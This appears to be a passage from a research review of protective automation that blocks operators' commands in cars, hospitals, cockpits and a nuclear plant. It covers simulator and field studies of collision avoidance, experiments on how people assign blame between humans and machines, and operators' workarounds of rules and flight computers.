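In the usual set-up, a driver has to change lanes while another vehicle is in the blind spot. Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*, tested this with ten students, who did mental arithmetic as they drove to make them less aware of the traffic. They drove first without help, then with each of two aids, a spoken warning and a system that cancelled their steering. Half of them had the warning first. They crashed in 13 of 20 dangerous lane changes without help, one of 20 with the warning and three of 20 with the block. They rated the two aids equally effective but found the warning more acceptable. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because the unaided drives always came first. The difference between one crash and three could easily be chance.

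The block did better in *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012), which compared it with a warning and with a steering wheel that became stiffer. Cancelling the steering prevented more collisions than stiffening the wheel, which did about as well as the warning. This time drivers found the block as acceptable as the alternatives. Itoh and Inagaki took the result as evidence that a system may sometimes have to violate the principle that the human keeps final authority.

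The second of three experiments in Muslim and Itoh's *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems* found a larger gap. It had four groups of ten drivers, and each driver faced four dangerous lane changes, making 40 per group. The unaided group crashed in 27 of the 40, the group whose system stiffened the steering wheel crashed in 10, and the group whose system cancelled the driver's steering crashed in none. The fourth group had an "adaptive" system, which cancelled the steering only if the other vehicle was completely hidden in the blind spot and otherwise stiffened the wheel. This group crashed five times, but its drivers trusted their system more than the third group trusted the one that always cancelled.

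Hard protection also worked better in a different emergency. Katzourakis, de Winter and colleagues (2014), in *Road-Departure Prevention in an Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Situation*, told 30 drivers to steer around an area marked off by pylons without leaving the road. A system that corrected the angle of the front wheels, whatever the driver did with the steering wheel, prevented road departures, but one that advised drivers by applying force to the steering wheel did not.

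These results agree with Inagaki and Sheridan's formulas, in which soft protection is less effective because drivers sometimes override it. But every lane change counted in these comparisons was dangerous, and the systems could detect the danger. The blocks were therefore correct, and a system that is always correct should obviously have final authority.

### When the driver has a reason to steer

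In a Japanese essay, *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* ("Can machines prevent accidents caused by human error?"), Inagaki (2018) described a petrol tanker that brakes suddenly in front of a car. The car's driver cannot stop in time and swerves without checking the next lane. If the car cancels the swerve because another vehicle is approaching in that lane, the surprised driver will probably turn the wheel harder and may hit the tanker while still trying to work out what is wrong.

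The machine can detect the steering but not the reason for it. The driver may have overlooked the approaching vehicle, may have seen it and judged it far enough away, or may be accepting one risk to escape a worse one. Inagaki thought a machine could not reliably tell these cases apart, so he considered soft protection safer for lane changes, even though it would allow some accidents when the driver is mistaken. He was more comfortable with hard protection against pressing the wrong pedal in a car park. A driver who stamps on the accelerator there almost certainly meant to brake, so blocking the command serves the driver's intention.

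The first of Muslim and Itoh's three experiments included an emergency much like the one with the tanker. *Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions* (Alzamili, 2020) describes the experiment in detail (Alzamili and Husam Muslim are the same person). It tested two systems, each with 24 drivers. When a driver began to steer towards a vehicle in the blind spot, one system sounded an alert and raised the torque needed to turn the wheel from 1 to 9.6 newton-metres, but the driver could still turn it. The other disconnected the steering wheel from the tyres and kept the car in its lane.

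Each driver met four hazards. Two were vehicles in the blind spot, which both systems could detect. The third was a car coming up from behind at 100 km/h, which the driver could see in the mirror but the systems could not detect. In the fourth, the system intervened because of a motorcycle in the next lane, and then the vehicle ahead suddenly stopped, which the systems could not detect. The driver could hardly avoid a crash by braking alone and had to steer.

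| Collisions | Stiffened wheel | Cancelled steering |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable hazards (48 events): with a vehicle in the next lane | 6 | 0 |
| Detectable hazards: with the vehicle ahead | 1 | 3 |
| Hazards beyond the system's design (48 events): with a vehicle in the next lane | 23 | 20 |
| Hazards beyond the system's design: with the vehicle ahead | 9 | 20 |
| Total | 39 | 43 |

The system that cancelled the driver's steering prevented all the side collisions it was designed to prevent, but drivers who had it hit the vehicle ahead more than twice as often when the hazard was one it was not designed to handle. One likely reason is that it sounded a tone when the danger in the next lane had passed but did not reconnect the steering until three seconds later, in which time a car at 80 km/h travels 67 metres.

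If every collision counts equally, these figures favour cancelled steering only when the system can detect more than two-thirds of the hazards. Alzamili set the proportion at half, but it could be very different on real roads. Drivers likewise accepted cancelled steering more readily than the stiffened wheel when the system was designed to handle the hazard, and less readily when it was not.

The 43 side collisions with hazards that the system was not designed to handle are also relevant to missed blocks. Muslim and Itoh reported that drivers in all three experiments assumed the systems were completely reliable. Some may have taken the absence of a block to mean that the lane was clear, as Billings feared pilots would. But the experiment with these collisions had no unaided group, so its drivers might have crashed just as often without any system.

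#### A block with the next lane empty

In *Subjective Acceptability of Canceling a Driver Steering Intervention*, Kuriyama, Homma and Kodaka (2024) staged a case in which the automation wrongly blocked a driver's steering. United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping allow a car to suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input would create an imminent risk of collision. Earlier experiments support allowing this, since some drivers who took over during automatic emergency braking swerved into another car, or switched off the braking and hit the obstacle faster.

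The Japan Automobile Research Institute ran the study with 42 of its own employees. Each sat in a simulated car that was driving itself at 100 km/h. The vehicle ahead hit a wreck and stopped suddenly. The participant's car braked hard, cancelled any attempt to steer, and hit the vehicle ahead at 23 km/h. For half of the participants, the next lane was full of traffic, so swerving would have caused another collision. For the others, the lane was empty and swerving would have avoided the crash.

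Only 18 of the 42 participants tried to steer, and the researchers questioned only those 18. Four of the eight with traffic beside them were at least somewhat satisfied with the system. Of the ten with an empty lane beside them, seven were dissatisfied and one was satisfied. Even so, six in each group said they could tolerate such a block if there was a good reason for it. All 18 read in the questionnaire that the car had refused the command to prevent a worse crash or a collision with nearby traffic, which was untrue for the ten with an empty lane.

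Some participants described the double bind in their own terms. One asked whether the driver or the car would be responsible if a refused command ended in an accident. Another could accept dying through their own fault, but did not want somebody else to die because the car had refused the driver's command. These remarks came from a handful of people who had just watched a simulated car crash, but they suggest that drivers worry about responsibility as well as whether the technology works.

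### How drivers respond to an intervention

People still give commands that a system cancels. In Alzamili's first experiment, drivers whose steering had no effect took longer to brake than those with a stiffened wheel. When the system was not designed for the hazard, they also turned the wheel further. Alzamili suggested that they were distracted because the steering wheel no longer matched the car's direction. Turning a disconnected wheel has no immediate effect, but it can leave the wheel at the wrong angle when the system reconnects it.

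If the steering wheel stays connected, a driver can stop an automatic manoeuvre by holding the wheel. Suzuki, Wakasugi and colleagues (2024), in *A Study of the Effectiveness of Collision evasive lateral manoeuvre systems*, tested systems that steer a car around an obstacle. Drivers avoided more collisions with these systems than without them. But when the system started the manoeuvre by itself, several attempts failed because the driver was restraining the wheel. A second type of system waited for the driver to begin steering, and in some trials it started too late.

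A driver who grips the wheel in an emergency overrides the automatic steering, but may not have meant to. Disconnecting the wheel prevents accidental overrides, but it also prevents deliberate ones. Requiring the driver to start the manoeuvre preserves the driver's authority, but loses the fast reaction that makes automatic steering useful.

Training can reduce these conflicts. *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System* (Muslim and Itoh, 2020) reports the third experiment in full. In it, 42 drivers came to the simulator once a week for a month. They drove without help in the first week. In the second, they read a two-page description and drove with the adaptive system. They had half an hour of illustrated instruction in the third week and half an hour of practical training in the fourth. Each driver met four dangerous lane changes every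 week, or 168 a week for the whole group.

| Week | Crashes in 168 dangerous lane changes | Average largest steering angle (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no system | 77 | 0.10 |
| 2: system and short description | 26 | 0.18 |
| 3: illustrated instruction | 8 | 0.05 |
| 4: practical training | 0 | 0.04 |

A "crash" here means vehicles came within one second of colliding, because the simulator did not reliably record contact. The system prevented about two-thirds of the crashes as soon as drivers had it, even though they steered more erratically than before. The rest disappeared over the next two weeks without any change to the system. Nine of the 26 crashes in the second week happened in the blind-spot scenario, where the driver could not override the steering. The driver still controlled the speed, so even a hard block on steering depended partly on the driver's cooperation.

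Drivers' ratings of their own understanding rose throughout. Their trust and acceptance rose in the third week, then dipped slightly in the fourth, when safety was highest. Muslim and Itoh interpreted the dip as a sign that trust was settling at an appropriate level. They may be right, but the drivers had seen the system perform almost perfectly by then, and the change was of borderline statistical significance. All the drivers went through the stages in the same order, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the training from that of practice with the same four hazards.

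Interventions can also differ in how abruptly they begin. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 83 people in a racing simulator. A program called a safety filter checked each command and changed it if necessary to keep the car on the track and away from other cars. The filter relied on a learned score that estimates how much safety margin the car would keep if it were driven as safely as possible from then on. A score of zero marks the last point from which the car can still avoid failure.

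A conventional filter leaves the driver alone until the score reaches zero, then takes over completely. The new one looks for the command closest to the driver's own that satisfies

h(next) − h(now) ≥ −α × h(now)

Here h is the score and α is greater than 0 and at most 1. The rule limits how much of the remaining margin the car can use in one step. If α is 0.1 and the score is 10, the next score must be at least 9. The filter therefore begins with small corrections while there is still room and makes larger ones as the car approaches the limit.

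Compared with driving unaided, the smooth filter made people safer and more satisfied without reducing their comfort or sense of agency. It was at least as safe as the conventional filter, and drivers felt more comfortable and more in control with it. Both filters are hard protection, because the driver cannot override their limits. People can evidently feel more in control without having more authority, so a driver's feeling of having been in charge is poor evidence of who should be held responsible for a crash.

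### What a simulator leaves out

None of these drivers could injure anyone, lose a licence or face a lawsuit. In the month-long study, drivers who crashed could not see or feel the crash, and they drove on. Muslim and Itoh designed it that way so that a crash would not affect later drives. But people who expect to be held accountable for an outcome may override the system either more readily or less readily than a volunteer would.

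Simulated traffic also contains far more emergencies than real traffic. In Alzamili's first experiment, four of each driver's 24 lane changes were dangerous. Drivers who meet a hazard every few minutes stay alert and soon learn what the system is for, but a driver whose car blocks one command in several years gets no such practice.

Rare wrong blocks are even harder to study. The 48 drivers in that experiment made 1,152 lane changes. If a system wrongly blocked one lane change in 1,000, an experiment of that size would produce about one wrong block, too few to analyse. If the experiment produced none, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 400. Researchers can stage a wrong block to learn how people react, as Kuriyama and colleagues did, but they need a system in regular use to find out how often wrong blocks happen.

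### A block on a dangerous prescription

In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) described a trial their team ran at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals, where clinicians had professional duties to real patients. The team tested a block on ordering warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. The hospitals already had pharmacists telephone any clinician who ordered the combination, but some clinicians kept prescribing it.

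In August 2006 the team randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, most of them resident doctors, either to continue with the telephone calls or to work with a nearly absolute block. The computer rejected the order for the second drug and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could get around the block either by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems. They entered that reason for only seven alerts.

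The team counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the block group, compared with 13.5% of the 148 orders in the other group that would have triggered an alert. Clinicians therefore reordered in 43% of cases with the block and 86.5% without it, a reduction of about half. Strom and Schinnar wrote that clinicians with the block were 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure is the reduction in the odds. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then weakened, although the groups still differed at the end.

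The block also delayed needed drugs for three patients and kept a fourth from getting one. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and two others waited one day and three days for warfarin. The fourth, who was critically ill, did not receive the antibiotic as a preventive treatment. The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the block could have caused. The university's ethics board nevertheless ended the trial early, after about six months. According to Penn Medicine, the same board had at first rejected the study because the block seemed so certain to work that withholding it from the other patients would be unethical.

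Those four delays are wrong blocks, and they happened even though the clinicians could override the machine. The message may have contributed, because it listed urgent need as an exception for the antibiotic but not for warfarin, which accounted for two of the delays. Clinicians could still have telephoned the pharmacy, but on a busy ward, a message that something is completely prohibited can discourage people from using authority they still have.

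The trial's measure of success could not distinguish right blocks from wrong ones. It counted a success whether the clinician had spared a patient a dangerous combination or given up on a drug the patient needed. Some patients should have both drugs. Penn Medicine said about 300 patients a year received both and gave patients with HIV as an example of when this can be justified.

The alerts concerned 52 patients. If the difference between the two groups was the same for patients as for alerts, the block kept roughly 23 of them from receiving the combination, and it delayed treatment for four. By the expected-value test, the block was worthwhile unless a delay did more than about six times as much harm, on average, as taking both drugs. This estimate is fragile because clinicians often triggered several alerts for one patient and may have reordered a drug after the ten minutes were up.

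Nobody knows whether the block did more harm than good. The team checked every month for delays that the block had caused, but measuring how much bleeding the drug combination caused would have required a further review of the records of patients who received both drugs. The ethics board therefore knew of four identifiable patients affected by delays but had no measure of the block's benefit. Its decision to end the block was defensible because the hospitals could go back to telephone calls, but it does not settle the question.

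## Experiments on whom people blame

Psychologists usually study blame by writing a short story about an accident, changing one detail, and giving each version to a different group of readers, who rate how much blame each party deserves. This method suits the double bind well because the writer can give the authority to the person or to the machine without changing the rest of the story. Readers also learn exactly who did what, whereas courts and investigators often have to work that out.

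### When a car overrules its driver

The stories closest to a blocked command are about cars. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) gave each car a main driver, who steered, and a standby driver, who could override the main driver. Either driver could be a person or the car's software. They published a revised version in 2020 as *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*.

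Each reader saw two accidents on a mountain road:

- In a missed intervention, a man is walking in the car's lane, the brakes have failed and the other lane is empty. The main driver wrongly stays in lane, the standby driver does nothing, and the car kills the man. Both drivers have made a mistake.
- In a bad intervention, the man is in the other lane. The main driver rightly stays in lane, but the standby driver overrides this decision and steers into him. Only the standby driver has made a mistake.

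The first study had 786 participants, all US residents from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each read about one pairing of drivers and rated both drivers on 100-point scales for blame and for how much they had caused the death. Blame and causation ratings did not differ significantly, so the averages below combine them.

| Main driver | Standby driver | Bad intervention: main driver | Bad intervention: standby driver | Missed intervention: main driver | Missed intervention: standby driver |
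|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 21 | 84 | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Software | 19 | 84 | 78 | 53 |
| Software | Human | 16 | 87 | 57 | 73 |
| Software | Software | 22 | 81 | 68 | 69 |

In the bad intervention with Hank steering and the software on standby, a machine wrongly overrules a person. Readers blamed the software much more than Hank (84 points to 19). They blamed the software as much as they blamed a human standby driver for the same mistake, and they blamed Hank no more than a driver whom another person had overruled. In a second study, 382 people read about the two mixed pairings, and the result was 78 to 24.

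People do not automatically blame the operator when a machine uses its authority badly. Awad and colleagues worried that drivers might learn not to correct a machine's mistaken override, because people would then blame the machine for the crash.

The story makes the judgement easy, though, because readers know that Hank was right and see the software steer into a man. At Bilbao, the jet hit the runway much as it might have if the pilots had never tried to raise the nose. When a machine blocks a correct command, the wreckage can look the same as if the operator had never given it, so an observer needs the flight data to tell which happened.

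When both drivers made a mistake, readers blamed the human more. In the missed block, where Hank steers badly and the software fails to correct him, they gave Hank 78 points of blame and the software 53. Much of the difference arose because readers were lenient towards software that shared the driving with a person. They gave standby software 69 points for failing to correct other software, but only 53 for failing to correct Hank. This leniency does not seem to come from seeing the software as a weaker driver, because readers rated it about as competent as the human.

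The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest. In the published analysis, being human added about 17 points of blame in each of the first two studies, but 10.7 in a later study of 375 people and only 2.6 in another of 2,000. When the drivers had to choose between killing one person and killing five, it added 3.6. All these differences are statistically significant, but 2.6 points out of 100 would hardly matter in a courtroom. Awad and colleagues' policy argument depends on the larger gap. They argued that juries may be too lenient with manufacturers when human and machine both fail, and that federal law, rather than lawsuits, may need to set the safety standard.

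### How an override adds to the blame

The second study also included a fully automated car, with Hank as a passenger who could do nothing. When this car failed to swerve, readers gave Hank 33 points of blame. When the car made the same mistake but Hank had an override that he did not use, his blame more than doubled to 70, and the machine's blame fell from 76 to 60. Awad and colleagues suggested that readers blamed even the passenger with no control because people may think passengers accept some responsibility by getting in.

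*In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference abstract, describes a similar comparison set in a hospital. Software that sorts incoming patients by urgency wrongly gives one of them a low priority, and the patient dies. The 260 participants in the first experiment read about a nurse who had to authorize each decision, who could step in when necessary, or who had no control once the system was running. Participants blamed the nurse almost equally in the first two cases. Taking away all control made a very large difference, more than 1.39 standard deviations, presumably by reducing the blame.

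Another 520 people read versions that also varied how well the system was designed for human control. In the good versions, the system reliably responded to the reasons that the people in charge would consider decisive, and at least one person understood its limits and likely effects. When the design did not meet these conditions, readers blamed the hospital's board and IT staff more, although the design explained only 2 to 3% of the variation in those ratings. They blamed the nurse operating the system just as much whether the design was good or bad.

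Participants in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* also judged the supervisor of a supervised AI system or robot more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people care if the operator could really have used the control, which none of these earlier results shows. The 250 participants read about a car that has been driving itself well for a long time when it meets a situation it cannot handle. It asks the driver to take over at once, and the driver fails to prevent a crash. In one version the driver had been watching the road. In the others, the car's entertainment system or a wandering mind had distracted the driver, briefly or for longer.

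Readers understood that distraction made drivers less aware and less able to take control, but their ratings of drivers' ability had no measurable effect on how much responsibility they assigned. They rated the car's responsibility about 65 points lower than the driver's, and the manufacturer's about 56 points lower. They held drivers whose minds had wandered as responsible as those who had chosen to use the screen. Beckers and colleagues concluded that the public does not follow the car engineers' rule that responsibility should not exceed ability.

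Readers could argue that a driver who is required to watch the road but doesn't is to blame for losing the ability to react. This is fair for the driver who was looking for a podcast, but less so for the daydreamer, since long monitoring makes minds wander. It does not apply to the attentive driver, whom readers also blamed far more than the car or its maker.

### What operators feel

Protective automation can also change how responsible operators feel. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone on ten short flights. On each flight the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always showed six actions, but for three of the four groups, support software greyed out some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one to choose from, depending on the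 group. The software never removed the correct action, but on the last flight no action was correct, and the drone crashed whatever the participant chose.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with all six. This suggests that a hard limit can remove most of an operator's options without making the operator feel less responsible, as long as some choice remains. The choice need not affect the outcome, since nobody could have prevented the last crash. People who had picked one action from several may still have thought that another would have worked.

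Decisions became more accurate only when the software left people one action, in effect making the choice for them, and not when it left them two or four. The restriction that improved safety was therefore the one that made people feel less responsible, and their ratings of the developer's responsibility did not rise to compensate.

Even participants who were offered only one action could reject it, but participants in all groups rejected every option in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues called this a pseudo-choice. They warned that designers might add such choices to keep a human formally responsible, and argued that regulators should not accept them as oversight. By the same reasoning, an override that the operator has no time to use would not count as oversight either.

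Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, studied how well people's feelings of responsibility match what they contribute. In their experiment, 60 students acted as factory inspectors. They judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed an alert system's verdict. Half of the students had a hard task, because good and defective items were often similar in length, and half had an easier one. Every student worked with both a poor alert system and a good one.

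Douer and Meyer calculated how much causal responsibility a perfectly rational inspector would have had, then measured the students' actual causal responsibility from their choices. The students also rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student's task | Alert system | Causal responsibility of a rational inspector | Measured causal responsibility | Student's own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
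| Hard | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easier | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easier | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The students judged their own part quite accurately, since their ratings rose and fell with the measured values. But those with the hard task and the good system interfered far more than they should have, as they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. Much of their extra causal responsibility came from overruling a system that was better at the task than they were.

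A second experiment, with 30 students, kept the system's accuracy high but made it much more likely to call an item defective, so that half of its red lights were wrong. Students relied on it much less, and their causal responsibility rose from 43% to 85%. A rational inspector would also have relied on it less, with responsibility rising from 12% to 73%. Makers of protective systems often prefer false alarms to misses, so operators may have good reason to overrule a machine even when it can tell safe from unsafe better than they can.

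### How observers and managers judge the operator

The same students also rated how responsible another person would remain when working with each system. These raw scores were higher than those they gave themselves, but the questions were different. When Douer and Meyer put both sets of ratings on a common scale, the gap in scores disappeared.

Watching someone else do a task may bias judgments of responsibility in a way that imagining it does not. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) repeated the hard task with 30 pairs of students. One student in each pair made the decisions while the other sat behind and watched. Averaged over both alert systems, the observers did not assign the decision-makers more responsibility than the decision-makers assigned themselves, but the observers' ratings depended less on the quality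 of the system. With the good system, decision-makers rated their own responsibility at 2.5 out of 7 and observers rated it at 3.1. With the poor one, the ratings were 4.5 and 4.2.

These differences are small, and they concern how much a person contributed to a harmless task. The results from the dairy that Douer and colleagues studied are more worrying, though they come from only five people: a control-room operator, a shift supervisor, a production worker, the quality manager and the chief financial officer. They read three stories about a worker who receives an alert that a milk tank is empty.

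In one story, the worker immediately obeys a false alert, and the cleaning cycle ruins 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. By the earlier calculation, the worker has no causal responsibility. The operator thought the worker had acted mostly correctly and had little responsibility, but the supervisor held the worker fully responsible, and the other three gave answers similar to the supervisor's. When the tank was only partly full and the loss was 2,000 shekels, the supervisor and the two managers assigned only partial responsibility. They explained that the alert was more plausible in this case, but outcome bias may also have influenced them.

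In the remaining story, the worker doubts the alert and goes to look into the tank. The alert is correct, so the check only delays production. Most of the five approved of the check, but the supervisor, the financial officer and the production worker considered the worker responsible for the cost of the delay. All three had also held the worker responsible for obeying a false alert. An employee in that control room could therefore expect blame both for trusting a false alert and for checking a true one, which is almost exactly the double bind Woods described.

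In the story, the supervisor's complaint about the ruined milk was reasonable. The supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and the worker could have called to ask. The calculation of zero responsibility left out this option, which costs less than a 15-minute trip to the tank. But the dairy's 30 tanks produce about 144 alerts a day, nearly all of them correct. By the dairy's own figures, calling before every cleaning would be worthwhile only if each call cost less than about 1.3 shekels. The worker looks careless mainly because everyone now knows which alert was false.

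Douer and colleagues described the answers as anecdotal. With only one respondent in each job, nobody can tell whether the managers were severe because of their position or their personalities. But theirs is the only one of these studies whose judges might really have had to discipline the operator.

### Evidence against a general habit

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* reports an experiment in which 198 people read six stories about a driver, either human or machine, whose mistake causes a crash. They blamed the machines more than the humans for the same mistakes, which suggests that people do not have a general habit of blaming the nearest human. They blamed both kinds of driver less when the situation was complex, so some readers make allowances for difficulty.

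Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, looked at people and machines that act independently, with neither supervising the other. Their three studies had 628 participants in all and included stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine. In the third study, the more they blamed either one, the less they blamed the other. In the hospital experiment, by contrast, the board and IT staff could get more blame without the nurse getting any less.

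The results of Meier and colleagues do not necessarily contradict those of Awad and colleagues. If the true gap between human and machine is nearer to 3 points than to 17, studies of this size could easily miss it. Supervision may also matter, since an operator who is supposed to catch the machine's errors can be at fault for those errors as well as for his or her own.

*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an earlier experiment in which a drone strike would stop a terrorist attack but might kill a child. Readers blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it. They blamed an autonomous drone or an AI agent about equally for either choice, although the consequences were the same as for the pilot. Readers may have assumed that the pilot was under orders and the machine was not.

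Most of this evidence fits a narrower claim, that people usually blame whoever they believe made the mistake, and that they count failing to use an available means of intervening as a mistake. They pay much less attention to whether the person had the time or information to use it well. The moral crumple zone therefore seems to apply mainly to operators who have an override. Operators who clearly have no override are blamed less, though rarely excused completely.

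### Readers, jurors and commanders

On a rating scale, a participant can give 80 points of blame to the driver and 80 to the car, but a jury's percentages have to add up to 100. Jurors also hear lawyers, experts and victims, and they argue with each other before deciding. The participants in these experiments were mostly students and people online, who spent a few minutes judging hypothetical harm. None of the experiments tested how juries deliberate or how commanders decide whether to punish a subordinate.

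In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, participants read about a legal decision that a human reviewer had made with help from an AI system, including how much authority the reviewer kept. They then rated how much control the reviewer had. Because these ratings partly repeat what participants had just read, they cannot establish that perceived control changed the blame.

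The Miami jury held a distracted driver more responsible than Tesla, just as participants in Awad and colleagues' study blamed a human more than a machine when both had failed. Asseline's prison sentence does not fit the participants' leniency towards Hank, an overruled driver, but Asseline's judges could point to his earlier mistakes, and Hank had made none.

The stories also leave out the situation that operators of protective automation have most reason to fear, in which the machine blocks an order and the evidence conflicts about whether it was right to do so. Hank never gives a command that the car refuses, and nobody disputes that he was right. A closer test would include such a conflict, and readers who could not be sure that the machine was wrong might be much less forgiving of the operator.

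## What operators report and do in service

Operators who work with a protective system for years can learn its faults, find ways around it and see what happens to colleagues who make mistakes, whereas simulator volunteers use one for a few hours at most. The most detailed account of how operators cope with a double bind comes from a nuclear power plant, where the limits were written rules.

### Following procedures to the letter

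After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission encouraged utilities to write detailed procedures. Managers at one plant also required "verbatim compliance", meaning that workers had to follow the procedures exactly. Larry Hirschhorn published a study of the results in 1993, which Woods and colleagues retold.

The procedures had gaps and sometimes contradicted each other, and workers faced situations the writers had not foreseen. Workers were responsible for the result however they handled these problems. If they followed a faulty procedure, they might do the job badly. They could ask for formal permission to depart from it, but asking every time would have slowed the plant's work considerably. If they went ahead without permission and their own solution failed, they might cause a safety problem or have to redo the work.

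Hirschhorn noted that the operators were licensed professionals whom the authorities could fine personally for errors, yet they were unsure how much freedom they had to act. He wrote that they felt accountable for events they could "neither influence nor control". The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had never fined individual operators until 1988, when it announced fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 current or former operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. They were fined for sleeping or not paying attention on duty, rather than for misjudging a procedure. The staff Hirschhorn studied may have overestimated the risk of a fine for an honest mistake, but the fear could still have affected how they worked.

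Staff coped by developing what Hirschhorn called a "covert work system", which one worker described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". They could officially request a change to a bad procedure, but the process was slow and cumbersome. Woods and colleagues found this unsurprising, since managers who granted changes freely would have seemed to undermine their own policy.

The covert system probably kept the plant running, but managers who saw the work getting done had little reason to suspect that the procedures were faulty. A worker whose improvisation failed could also hardly claim that a supervisor had approved it. This evidence comes from only one plant, and Woods and colleagues gave no figures for how often staff departed from the rules or whether safety suffered when they did.

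#### Why paper can bind like a machine

Woods and colleagues argued that instructions from a manual and instructions from a computer have the same weakness, because someone has to decide in advance what should happen in situations that nobody can fully foresee. The operator can see the actual situation but has to answer for the result of a decision that someone else has largely made.

Operators can err by following such rules too rigidly or by adapting them badly, and studies of nuclear operators in simulated and real accidents found both errors. Longer instructions help only up to a point, because covering every exception makes the ordinary cases harder to follow. Explaining the purpose of each step may work better. In a 1984 experiment that Woods and colleagues cited, people who assembled an electrical circuit from a bare list of steps made more errors than people whose instructions also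 explained how the circuit worked.

A written rule, unlike a machine, cannot physically stop anyone. It works like soft protection, except that the resistance comes from the threat of punishment instead of a heavier control. The plant's workers could therefore depart from the rules quietly, which a pilot who runs into a hard limit cannot do.

### Automation that is strong and silent

Woods and Sarter studied airline pilots through conversations, surveys, incident reports and full simulated flights. They described cockpit automation that could do a great deal by itself, sometimes showed the crew little about what it was doing, and was difficult to direct when time was short. They paraphrased pilots' questions about it, such as "Why did it do that?" and "How do I stop this machine from doing this?"

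Crews usually discovered a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, not from the displays. For instance, they might notice that the aircraft had flown past the point where it should have started to descend. By then they could have too little time to correct the problem.

Two of their studies, both titled *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, concerned the A320. Woods and Sarter (1997) examined experience in airline service, and Sarter and Woods (2000) reported on simulated flights. Both identified a lack of "mode awareness", knowing what the automation is doing now and what it will do next. The earlier paper attributed this to a mismatch between the characteristics and abilities of people and those of machines, and Sarter and Woods did not regard it as simply a failing of pilots.

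Most of this automation carries out pilots' instructions rather than blocking them. But a lack of feedback matters at least as much when a system blocks a command, because a pilot who does not know that a limit is active cannot decide whether to override it. For several critical seconds, the crew at Warsaw did not know that a limit was active.

Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they had too little time to teach the whole system. Some taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest in service, and some said their airlines did not use certain features at all. One remark was that the most important thing to learn was "when to click it off". Woods and Sarter found that competition pushed airlines to shorten training, often in the belief that better automation required less of it. Shorter training may have given pilots less practice in deciding when to switch the automation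 off, the judgement that makes an override useful.

### Tricking the flight computer

For the *Advanced Technology Aircraft Safety Survey Report* (1998) by Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, airlines in the Asia-Pacific region distributed 5,023 questionnaires to pilots of highly automated aircraft, and 1,268 pilots replied anonymously. Of those who replied, 42% agreed that they were sometimes forced to "trick" the flight management computer, which plans and flies the route, by entering false data. For example, a pilot might enter 240 knots to make the aircraft hold 250.

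Pilots usually wanted to make the aircraft descend along the right path. They most often did this by moving the computer's end-of-descent point, but some entered a false speed or wind. First officers were more likely than captains to report using these workarounds (48% to 39%). Yet 73% of all the pilots called the computer and its controls user-friendly, so workarounds do not necessarily mean that operators dislike a system.

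The flight management computer does not enforce safety limits, so these figures do not measure how often pilots evade protective automation. The pilots' tricks do resemble what happened at the nuclear plant. The Bureau found that many had become a kind of standard procedure, although the airlines' written policies did not mention them. If a false entry caused an accident, the pilot would struggle to cite a rule that allowed the entry.

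The Bureau called the practice a significant safety concern. It also worried about honest mistakes, because its researchers had found that the computer would accept a descent that ended below airfield level. It wanted manufacturers to reduce or eliminate the computer's ability to accept illogical data. That would catch some dangerous mistakes, but it could also block some of the pilots' tricks. Unless manufacturers first fixed the faults that made the tricks necessary, pilots would still be responsible for a bad descent but would have fewer ways to correct it.

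### Hard limits and soft limits in flight

Few pilots have compared hard and soft limits in real aircraft under similar conditions. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999) described tests by a committee of the US pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association. Four of its members flew a Boeing 777, which has soft limits, and three of the four also flew an Airbus A330, which has hard ones. In both aircraft they practised the emergency climb that pilots make when warned that they are about to hit the ground.

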